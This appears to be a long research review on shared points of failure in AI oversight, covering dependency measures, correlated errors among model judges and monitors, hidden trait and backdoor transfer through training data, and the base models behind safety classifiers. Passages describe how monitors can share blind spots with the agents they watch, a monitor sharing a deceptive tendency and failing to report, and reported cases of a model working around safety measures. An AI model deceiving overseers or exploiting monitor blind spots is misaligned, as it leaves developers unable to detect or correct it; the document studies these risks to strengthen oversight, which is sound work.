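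The terms used to describe dependencies on the web are also useful for other networks. A site has a direct dependency on a provider it uses itself, and an indirect dependency on a provider that one of its own providers uses. A dependency is critical if the site has no substitute for it. A provider's concentration is the number of sites that depend on it directly or indirectly. Its impact is the number that depend on it critically, and so would fail if it did. If 100 sites use a provider and 20 of them have a backup, its concentration is 100 and its impact is 80.

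Ownership was hard to trace because one company can use several domain names. YouTube's DNS servers have addresses ending in google.com, so comparing names would wrongly count Google as an outside supplier. Similarly, a site with servers at both alicdn.com and alibabadns.com seems to have a backup, but Alibaba owns both. Kashaf and colleagues therefore combined the names with security certificates and administrative records. On a random sample of 100 sites, their method identified every outside DNS supplier correctly, compared with 97% for names alone and 56% for administrative records alone. They left out the 18% of sites they could not classify.

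In one study of websites, 89% of the sites depended critically on at least one outside provider. For each type of service, the failure of the three largest providers together could affect 50–70% of the sites. Only 1% of sites depended critically and directly on the DNS company DNSMadeEasy, but so did DigiCert, the largest certificate authority. Counting the sites that relied on DigiCert raised the figure to 25%. A count of direct dependencies alone would therefore have made DNSMadeEasy look like a minor provider.

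The Dyn attack did not lead most sites to reduce their dependence on outside providers. Twitter added its own DNS servers as a backup, but critical dependency on outside providers rose by 1–4.7% between 2016 and 2020, depending on the service. Kashaf and colleagues had no data on providers' capacity, so they could estimate how much damage a failure would do but not how likely it was. They also could not detect suppliers that leave no trace on a visitor's computer.

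Another incident from 2016 is closer to the problem of a shared blind spot. GlobalSign, a certificate authority, mistakenly marked valid certificates as revoked. Its service was running but gave wrong answers, so browsers blocked sites such as Dropbox and the Guardian. Because computers had stored those answers, the disruption lasted more than a week, far longer than the Dyn outage.

### VPN apps

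DNS suppliers are fairly easy to trace because their records are public, but owners who want to conceal a connection are harder to find. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's internet traffic through an encrypted tunnel to the provider's server, so the user must trust whoever runs that server. In *Hidden Links*, Mixon-Baca, Knockel and Crandall (2025) looked for undisclosed connections between VPN apps presented as separate.

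The researchers started with the 100 most downloaded VPN apps and, as CyberInsider reports, narrowed the list to 50 from providers outside the United States. They found three families of providers by searching business filings, taking apart the apps' code and examining network traffic. One family consisted of Innovative Connecting, Autumn Breeze and Lemon Clove, which earlier researchers had linked to China's People's Liberation Army. TechRadar's *Over 20 VPN apps with 700 million users* counts 21 apps with undisclosed links. Users who switched between apps in the same family would still have been trusting the same people.

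The three kinds of evidence differ in strength. Filings can show that two companies share a director or address, but an owner can hide behind nominees. Similar code may only mean that two companies bought the same software. Shared credentials are stronger evidence, because if one app's password works on another's servers, the two share at least some working infrastructure. The team found the same server passwords in apps with different names, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes tools for getting around censorship.

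The same credentials were also a security flaw. Arizona State University's *Think your VPN keeps you safe?* reports that some of the apps contained identical encryption keys. Anyone who extracted one of these keys from one app could use it against the others. Citizen Lab's *Hidden Links* (2025), a statement from the research group where Knockel works, adds that hiding the relationships misleads customers about how secure the products are.

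The study cannot show how common secret families of apps are in the whole market, because the team chose popular apps from particular places. Failure to find a link also does not prove that two apps are independent, because more careful owners would have used different code and passwords.

### Objections to the measures

In *Defining Decentralization*, Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026) argue that the usual measures take a system's architecture for granted. To calculate the Nakamoto coefficient, for example, an investigator must already know which parties matter and how much control is too much. Most organisations have no threshold like Bitcoin's, which can be calculated even though it changes with network delays.

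Their other main objection is that the measures cover what each party has but not how the parties depend on one another. Suppose four checks use two hosts, X and Y, and two funders, F and G. In the first arrangement, F funds both checks on X, and G funds both checks on Y. In the second, each host serves one check from each funder. The HHI is 0.5 for both hosts and funders in either arrangement, but losing X and G stops all four checks in the first and only three in the second. If each host and funder has an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, the chance that all four checks stop is 3.6% in the first arrangement and 2.0% in the second.

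Szeląg and colleagues propose two measures based on the graph, one for the effect of losing points and one for losing connections. These avoid the problem, but they require a much fuller map of the network than a list of market shares provides.

Even the shares depend on judgement. In a later *SoK*, Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues (2025) found that researchers could change their results substantially by leaving out small holders or counting blocks over a different period. In blockchains that use miners, having more active participants did not reliably mean that power was spread more evenly. Anyone who publishes a concentration figure should therefore explain how they grouped the parties and which ones they left out.

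Lynham and Goodell argue that spreading out control does not by itself protect a blockchain from attempts to rewrite its records. It only changes who could force a rewrite, from a foundation to a large group of users. Their case is mainly theoretical, and they leave part of the proof to future work. Ovezik and colleagues also accept that decentralisation guarantees neither security nor stability, and that a centralised system can sometimes be safer. A low HHI is therefore weak evidence of safety, though a high one is still a good reason to look for a single point of failure.

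### What changes for AI oversight

A blockchain fails when enough of its participants fail or collude, and a website fails when it loses any one service it cannot replace. In AI oversight, one working check can be enough, because an attacker or an accident would have to get past every check. AI oversight therefore has no equivalent of a blockchain's 51% threshold.

The table illustrates the difference using the five invented evaluators from the start of this reference, each with an equal share. The last column shows the number of failures within a layer needed to stop all five.

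| Layer | HHI | Nakamoto coefficient | Failures needed to stop all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 0.20 | 3 | 5 |
| Graders (judge model J, human graders) | 0.68 | 1 | 2 |
| Funders (F, a university, an endowment) | 0.44 | 1 | 3 |
| Access (the company) | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

The Nakamoto coefficient is 1 for graders, funders and access, even though the three are not equally dangerous. Only a refusal of access would stop all five evaluators on its own.

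A more suitable measure is the smallest set of components whose joint failure leaves a given risk unchecked, which reliability engineers call the minimum cut set. To find it, the investigator lists everything each check needs, then looks for the smallest group of components that includes at least one item from every list. The company's permission is on all five lists, so here the minimum cut set has one member.

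If a law guaranteed access, the smallest failure set would have two members. One such set is the grader J and the funder F. J's failure would defeat Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm, and the loss of F's money would stop Hazel. An investigator who studied one layer at a time would miss this combination because graders and funders are in different layers.

The investigator has to repeat the exercise for each risk at each company. Suppose access is still guaranteed, but Alder and Birch test only for help with biological weapons, while Cedar, Elm and Hazel test only for help with cyberattacks. The company could still truthfully say that five outside evaluators had tested its model, but J's failure alone would leave the biological risk unchecked, and F's failure alone would leave the cyber risk unchecked.

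The graph should also include whoever receives the warnings. If all five evaluators can report only to the company's safety team, that team is a single point of failure. And if the team acts only when most evaluators agree that there is a danger, three evaluators missing it would be enough to prevent action.

Variety also has fewer drawbacks in AI oversight than in a blockchain. Blockchain nodes have to agree, so differences between their programs can cause a failure. Sultanik and colleagues report that the Ethereum blockchain split in two in August 2021, when some mining pools had not installed a patch. Evaluators do not have to agree, and when one raises an alarm and another does not, the company has a reason to investigate.

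The size of the smallest failure set does not show how likely those failures are. Two unreliable components may be more likely to fail together than one very reliable component is to fail alone. The measure also treats each check as either working or not, so it has to be combined with error correlations, which describe how often working checks miss the same fault.

The biggest practical difference for AI oversight is access to data. Blockchain researchers can read a public ledger, Kashaf and colleagues could query public DNS records, and anyone can download a VPN app and take it apart, but the contracts, judge models and funding behind an AI evaluation are often private. Each undisclosed dependency adds another way for a check to fail, so it can shrink the smallest failure set but never enlarge it. The size calculated from public documents is therefore best treated as a maximum, unless there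 is reason to expect undisclosed backups, which could enlarge the set.

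## Experiments on models that make the same mistakes

Researchers measure how often different models miss the same fault by giving many models the same questions and comparing their mistakes. Most of these experiments use exam questions or short factual claims, so their results are better evidence about language models in general than about any monitor in use.

### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

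In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard at the company Hugging Face, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford University. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. On the Hugging Face questions this happened 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% if the models had picked wrong options at random. On Helm it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. One Google model and one from the company Writer made the same choice on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the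 two.

The random baseline probably exaggerates the excess. Exam writers often include a tempting wrong answer, and two unrelated models could both fall for it.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs agreed most. On the Hugging Face questions, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. On Helm, the same difference in accuracy added 13.5 points, while a shared developer added 2.2. On the résumés, the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from chance.

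Measuring how often two models agree when both are wrong leaves out how often both are wrong. Two monitors that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" always agree when both are wrong about an item, so the important number for them is how often they err on the same items.

One of Kim and colleagues' simulations comes closer to this. Twenty firms each rank the same job applicants with a randomly chosen model and interview the top quarter. About 20% of applicants get no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms' rankings were independent.

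### A similarity measure that allows for accuracy

Accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) to remove this effect:

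CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. For each question, this probability is found by multiplying the probabilities the two models give to each option and adding up the products.

Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and every question has m options, then

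chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

The first term covers agreement on the correct option and the second covers agreement on a wrong one. For two models that are 90% accurate on four-option questions, chance agreement is 81.3%. If they agree 90% of the time, CAPA is 0.46. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. Unlike the error correlation ρ, CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Like Kim and colleagues' baseline, it assumes that a model that answers incorrectly is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options.

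Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in the same group that came from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty explained little of the trend. This study and the one by Kim and colleagues used models from early 2025 or before, so neither can show whether the trend has continued.

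### Judges and teachers that share a model's mistakes

Goel and colleagues also tested whether a judge model's similarity to the model it grades affects the grading. Nine judges marked 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

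Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, because accurate models earn high scores and also resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51% against 41%. Barring models from grading their own answers would not remove this bias.

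Kim and colleagues found a related distortion when they used one model's answers as the answer key for others. The judge model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

Similarity also affects how much one model can teach another. In weak-to-strong training, a small model labels the data used to train a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Goel and colleagues tried 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Training raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the 79.2% of the small models that labeled their data.

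The gains were largest on tasks where the two models' mistakes differed most. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. A teacher with different weaknesses can correct some of the student's errors that a similar teacher would mostly repeat. Goel and colleagues caution that their results are correlations. Proving that similarity causes these effects would require a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

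### Proving shared error without the answers

Gorbett and colleagues studied a simple form of oversight in which two models judge the same set of claims that neither wrote. They used 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The five datasets included factual statements, common misconceptions and film reviews.

They read each model's verdict from the probability it gave to answering "yes" when asked whether the claim was true, and separately from a linear probe on its internal activity. They built two types of probe. The mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activity for true and false claims, and the logistic probe uses logistic regression to separate true claims from false ones.

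The probes made fewer shared mistakes than the text answers. When Gorbett and colleagues set the text answers to accept as many claims as the probes did, both text answers in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims, compared with 9.1% for pairs of mass-mean probes. In the same comparison with logistic probes, the figures were 14.5% and 8.8%. The probes shared fewer mistakes because they were more accurate, as their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers. They also had an advantage in the comparison because they had learned from labelled examples and the text answers had not.

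Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues' consistency check avoids this by pairing each claim with its opposite. For example, it might pair "61 is less than 72" with "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they have made the same mistake.

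The check gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors. Suppose two models review 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the check proves six shared errors. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the check misses the shared error.

For text answers, the check proved 71–98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. This was partly because the models tended to say yes to everything, and the range fell to 30–78% when this bias was removed. For probes, the range was 5–77%. On three of the datasets, 8–37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their text answers were false, and the check could prove that at least 2–11% were false.

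The check works worst on consistent models, because a model that always accepts one claim and rejects its opposite never contradicts itself, even when it is wrong. A result of zero is therefore no evidence that two checkers are independent. Gorbett and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a higher minimum from the same unlabelled verdicts without further assumptions.

They then trained a classifier to pick out shared errors from the claims that both mass-mean probes accepted. Given one shared error and one true claim, it ranked the error as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar datasets, but only about 64% of the time on new ones. Giving the classifier both models' internal activity worked no better than giving it only the better model's. More accurate probes, trained only to tell true claims from false ones, did better than the classifier on the familiar datasets.

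### Panels, and the cases every model fails

Adding models does not necessarily solve the problem. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families but were worth only about two independent votes. They labelled the logical relationship between the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs, and the label that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges.

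On this task, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli needed the correct labels to identify the best judge, so a developer without them might not have known which judge to use. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

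Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so the judges' answers may have differed from the majority opinion without being wrong. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a group fails the same question. If all the models are wrong on the same 5% of questions, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 95% of the time. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. This estimate is imprecise because there were so few joint failures (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%.

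The question format made a large difference to how many questions all the models got wrong. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, first as multiple choice and then without the options. In multiple-choice form, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without the options, all the models failed the same ten questions, or 12.7%. When many models guess among a few options, at least one is likely to be right by luck, which hides the questions that none of them can answer. A panel of five judge models graded the free-text answers, so mistakes shared by the judges could have affected this result.

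Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that disagreement among judges cannot reveal an error that affects all of them equally. Suppose every judge gives an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and every judge may have overrated it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so developers cannot tell from the scores alone which is true. Adding judges with the same error does not help, and averaging the scores removes only the errors that differ between judges.

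Solving this problem requires an outside measure of quality, such as a program that checks the answer exactly. If the reference is a single stronger model, its own errors look just like an error shared by all the judges, so Afrin and Shihab propose using two references with unrelated errors. Gorbett and colleagues' consistency check partly avoids the problem by adding the outside fact that exactly one claim in each pair is true.

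Shared errors do more damage when a developer uses judges to select answers. If a developer generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, that answer may have won because the judges overrated it. Afrin and Shihab give an upper limit on the expected overrating. The part of the limit that comes from random variation in the judges' errors grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers, so it is about 70% higher for 1,000 answers than for 10.

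### Traits that pass through training data

Models may also share weaknesses because developers train one on text that another produced. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour could pass between models in the same way.

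Nature published a later version in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. According to a Nature Asia summary, the traits were simple and the mechanism remained unclear.

Cloud and colleagues concluded that the teacher and student had to share a base model. Later work has weakened that conclusion. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture, and found some transfer in every case.

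But the effect was much weaker between different models. When teacher and student were the same model from the Pythia family, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any student in the comparison group. In those students, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, only 19% of students showed a preference that strong, and the typical rise was 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers the explanation that a preference corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, and that the part of this direction that affects unrelated text is largely specific to each model.

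Researchers also disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that restricts how far training can change a model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, reject this explanation. In their main experiment, they trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time with the most restrictive form of LoRA, and 3% of the time when training could change all of its weights freely. But other ways of restraining the training also strengthened the effect, as did adding more data. Tang and colleagues also found transfer without LoRA.

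Models can pass on skills as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on text from a teacher that had learned to count letters reached 59.8% accuracy at the task in the most successful set-up, a gain of 32.5 percentage points. The paper also reports the transfer of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* that a preference a student learned from numbers can change the pictures an image generator produces when it uses that student to interpret text.

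These results suggest that a monitor could acquire the faults of the model it watches if both start from the same base model and the developer trains the monitor on the other model's output. Removing suspicious text from that output may not prevent this. None of these experiments tested whether a monitor trained this way became worse at monitoring.

### Does a different model family help?

People often recommend choosing a checker from a different model family. The evidence supports this for traits that pass through training data, because transfer is usually far weaker between different base models, but the benefit is smaller and less reliable for ordinary mistakes.

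| Study and measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| The same probes, false agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| The same probes, false agreement | 8.4% | 8.9% |
| Kohli, error correlation, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, error correlation, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
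| Chen, error correlation, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Correlation was lower across families in every comparison, but false agreement barely changed in Gorbett and colleagues' study, partly because two of their five families contained only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs, which made such pairs look worse.

When Gorbett and colleagues left these two models out, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% both within and across families. With mass-mean probes it was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared only models of similar size. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing whether two models share a family reveals little about how often they falsely agree.

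Each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs of judges combined models from different developers. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family reduced the panel from 2.2 effective votes to 1.9. The best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items.

The strongest evidence for mixing model families comes from models that check each other's work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much more often an answer was correct if a checker had accepted it. Checkers from another family gave the largest improvement, and models checking their own answers gave the smallest. The improvement was also smaller when the two models' answers were more alike. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong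 answers from themselves or their own family.

The difference from Gorbett and colleagues' result may arise because a model's wrong answer is often one that its relatives would also have given. A checker from the same family doesn't have this problem when neither model wrote the claim. But shared blind spots may not fully explain weak self-checking. Lu and colleagues found signs that the Qwen3 models had already checked their own work in 96% of their answers, which left less for a second check to find. They also counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although both come from Alibaba, so their result doesn't only reflect a change of developer.

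Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, obtained a similar result with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had written this material, according to the experiment's logs. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. That was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model.

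*Hard2Verify* (2025) supports the reply that accuracy may matter more than diversity. It tested how well models check individual steps of difficult mathematical answers, and found that Claude Sonnet 4 labelled nearly every step as correct and could not find errors in stronger models' work. GPT-5 was worse at finding errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers than in its own.

The joint-error formula shows how error rates and correlation trade off. Suppose two checkers each miss 21% of false claims, about the average error rate for the mass-mean probes, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. About 10.4% of false claims then get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.7%, as does lowering both error rates to 18.3% while the correlation stays at 0.36. Cutting both error rates by about an eighth therefore helps as much as switching families does on average.

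Diversity matters more when checkers are very accurate. If each checker misses only 1% of false claims, both error rates would have to fall by more than a quarter to match the benefit of the same reduction in correlation. Developers may find it hard to improve accuracy and diversity independently, though, because Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

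The answer also depends on how the system uses its checkers. In a majority vote, weak members can outvote a strong one. Chen formed every group of three from 15 models and found that, on difficult questions, the majority was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member. When Chen compared models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. When an alarm from any one checker is enough, a weaker model does this kind of harm only if it replaces a better one.

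When two checkers are equally accurate, choosing the one from a different model family is therefore a reasonable default, particularly if the other would be checking work by a model from its own family. But a difference in family is not evidence of effective independence. Finding out how a particular pair performs requires testing that pair on material like what it will review.

### What these tests cannot show about deployed monitors

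A monitor may have to read a long record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether something in it is dangerous. Answering multiple-choice questions is much easier, because the model is given the possible answers and knows where to look. Fixed claims also isolate the thing to be judged. A monitor could recognise a dangerous action when asked about it directly and still overlook it among thousands of harmless ones. If two monitors both overlooked it this way, none of the experiments on fixed claims would have counted it as a shared error.

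The claims also came from existing datasets, not from the model under supervision. Gorbett and colleagues point out that errors may be more correlated when one model judges what another has written. Lu and colleagues' results suggest the same for models in one family. Song's planted errors are closer to real review work, but the person or model planting them chooses which kinds to include, and an AI system's own errors may be different.

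Most of the experiments also tested models without the instructions, extra training and alarm thresholds that turn a model into a monitor. Two monitors built on the same model could miss different faults if they look for different things, and two built on unrelated models could miss the same faults if their instructions are nearly identical. Gorbett and colleagues also switched off step-by-step reasoning, which a deployed monitor may rely on, in the six models that offered it.

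Finally, false claims were common in these datasets, whereas dangerous actions in ordinary use should be rare. A developer may therefore set a monitor's alarm threshold high, so that false alarms don't overwhelm the people who review them. A high threshold changes which faults the monitor misses, and could make the correlation between two monitors higher or lower than in the experiments.

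## What automated monitors have in common: base models, training data and assumptions

Whether the monitors now in use miss the same faults depends partly on what they have in common. Public documents show some of this: the base models the monitors are built on, some of the data their makers used, and the conditions they work under.

### Nine products, five base families

Safety classifiers are models that label a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. They are the easiest monitors to trace because the makers of downloadable ones usually name the base model. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 classifiers from nine product lines and listed their origins.

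| Product line | Maker | Base model | Main training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (5 models) | Meta | Llama 2 to Llama 4 | HH-RLHF and in-house data (version 4: in-house only) |
| NemotronGuard (1) | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 | NVIDIA's own safety dataset |
| ShieldGemma (2) | Google | Gemma 2 | HH-RLHF and in-house data |
| WildGuard (1) | Ai2 | Mistral v0.3 | WildGuardTrain |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (1) | OpenAI | gpt-oss | In-house data |
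| PolyGuard (2) | Carnegie Mellon and Ai2 | Qwen2.5 | PolyGuardMix |
| Octopus (1) | Alibaba | Qwen2.5 | S-Eval |
| Qwen3Guard (3) | Alibaba | Qwen3 | In-house data |
| YuFeng-XGuard (2) | Alibaba | Qwen3 | XGuard-Train and in-house data |

Eight of the 18 models are built on Alibaba's Qwen, six on Meta's Llama, two on Gemma, and one each on Mistral and gpt-oss. Of the nine product lines, four use Qwen and two use Llama. On either count, it takes two families to make up more than half the list, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 2. A company that bought PolyGuard and Octopus from their separate suppliers would still depend on a single base family.

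Other papers add more classifiers but no sixth family. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) lists MD-Judge, built on Mistral, and an Aegis classifier, built on Llama. Its entry for Aegis describes a 7-billion-parameter model made from an 8-billion-parameter one. Further training does not normally change a model's size, so one of those figures is probably wrong, and even public records of a monitor's origins may need checking.

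These figures count products and don't measure how much traffic each one screens. There appear to be no public figures on that. If all nine product lines screened equal amounts of traffic, the Qwen-based ones would handle 44% of it. If gpt-oss-safeguard screened 90% and the other eight shared the rest equally, the Qwen-based ones would handle only 5%. The list also covers only classifiers that anyone can download, so it leaves out the private ones that large developers build for their own services.

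### Shared data and labels

Classifiers with different base models can still share training data. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma both used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which people compared pairs of AI answers. Six of the 18 classifiers, from two base families, depend on it. If HH-RLHF has few examples of a certain kind of harm, both Llama Guard and ShieldGemma could be weak at detecting that harm, unless the companies' in-house data filled the gap. Thirteen of the 18 classifiers used some in-house data, which outsiders generally cannot inspect.

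Labels are harder to trace. Developers often use a language model to decide which training examples are unsafe. Any classifier trained on those labels can inherit the model's mistakes, whatever its own base model. Wu and colleagues' list does not include the models that produced the labels, so it could be hard to see when classifiers share this dependency.

A single monitor can depend on several earlier models and datasets. To build the classifier in *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 1,000 examples from four public datasets as conversations and records of AI agents' actions. They then used the results to train a version of Qwen3Guard, which is itself derived from Qwen3.

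*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) notes that model-generated prompts tend to be cleaner and more uniform than real ones, which makes a classifier look more accurate than it would be with real users. If several makers train and test on generated prompts, they could all overestimate their classifiers' accuracy for this reason.

The same problem may affect comparisons between classifiers. In Wu and colleagues' test, the labels came from a majority vote of three models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi K2.5. Human experts relabelled an item when none of the models in the majority could quote text to support its verdict. PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard, both based on Qwen, performed best, and Wu and colleagues suggest that Qwen is a stronger base for this work. But Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models similar to themselves, so part of the lead could come from the classifiers' similarity to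 Qwen3.5-Plus. The effect may be small, since Qwen3.5-Plus had only one of the three votes. Relabelling a sample without any Qwen model would help settle the question.

### Developers that use their own models as monitors

Large developers often monitor their models with other copies or versions of the same models. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI disclosed in March. GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's own models, reads each coding session after it ends, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. The system sends suspicious cases to people.

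Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that the monitoring system covers about 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. Anthropic also reviews sessions after they end, through several automated stages, and its staff read roughly thirty summaries a week. At either company, a warning may arrive after an agent's code has become part of the company's software.

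Developers also grade new models automatically. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had it rewrite the last answer in conversations that resembled recent use of an earlier model, then used automated labelling to estimate how it would behave. Anthropic ran an automated audit of Mythos 5.1 and found slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than in Opus 5. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic also found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety measures. Automated checks can therefore produce unwelcome findings about a company's own models, but those findings don't show what the checks missed.

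A developer has good reasons to use its own model as a monitor. A weaker model from another supplier might miss more, and sending that supplier internal code would create a security risk. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that automated tools could oversee AI agents better or more cheaply than people can. Companies can also monitor agents continuously, whereas monitoring human employees that way would be impractical and socially unacceptable.

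An agent and its monitor may share a base model and overlook the same flaw. If training has given that model a tendency to deceive its developer, the monitor might have the same tendency and fail to report problems it detects. Using an older model as the monitor avoids some of this risk, but not if both versions were trained on similar data. Changing the agent's model can also cause problems. Help Net Security describes how a new agent can immediately behave differently from its predecessor while the monitor still applies rules written for the old agent.

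The dependency is greater when AI agents write the safety code. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) studies a hypothetical developer reconstructed from real companies' public documents. Help Net Security explains that as the agents' code, tests and notes accumulate, human reviewers come to use them as the standard for what is normal. If the agents have a consistent blind spot, their tests will have it too. Reviewers also tend to accept the explanation an agent attaches to its work, which makes their review less independent.

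*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the same circularity in Google DeepMind's argument that its models are incapable of scheming (secretly working against their developers). The argument assumes that oversight is effective, but AI systems may help write the monitors, evaluators and logging systems that later oversee AI. Both analyses describe what could go wrong, but neither shows that an agent's blind spot has disabled a real monitor.

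Carlucci and colleagues found four controls on coding agents that developers describe in some detail in public documents: access rights, lists of permitted commands, automated tests for risky code changes, and sandboxes that confine the agent. The documents did not specify who sets the policy for any of the four. If one team or one AI model writes all four policies, a single mistake could weaken every control. Developers may well have assigned the policies to different people, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

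### Many agents, three model families

The AI agents that monitors watch also depend on a few model families. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer warns that a price change, outage or decline in safety in one model could affect hundreds of agents.

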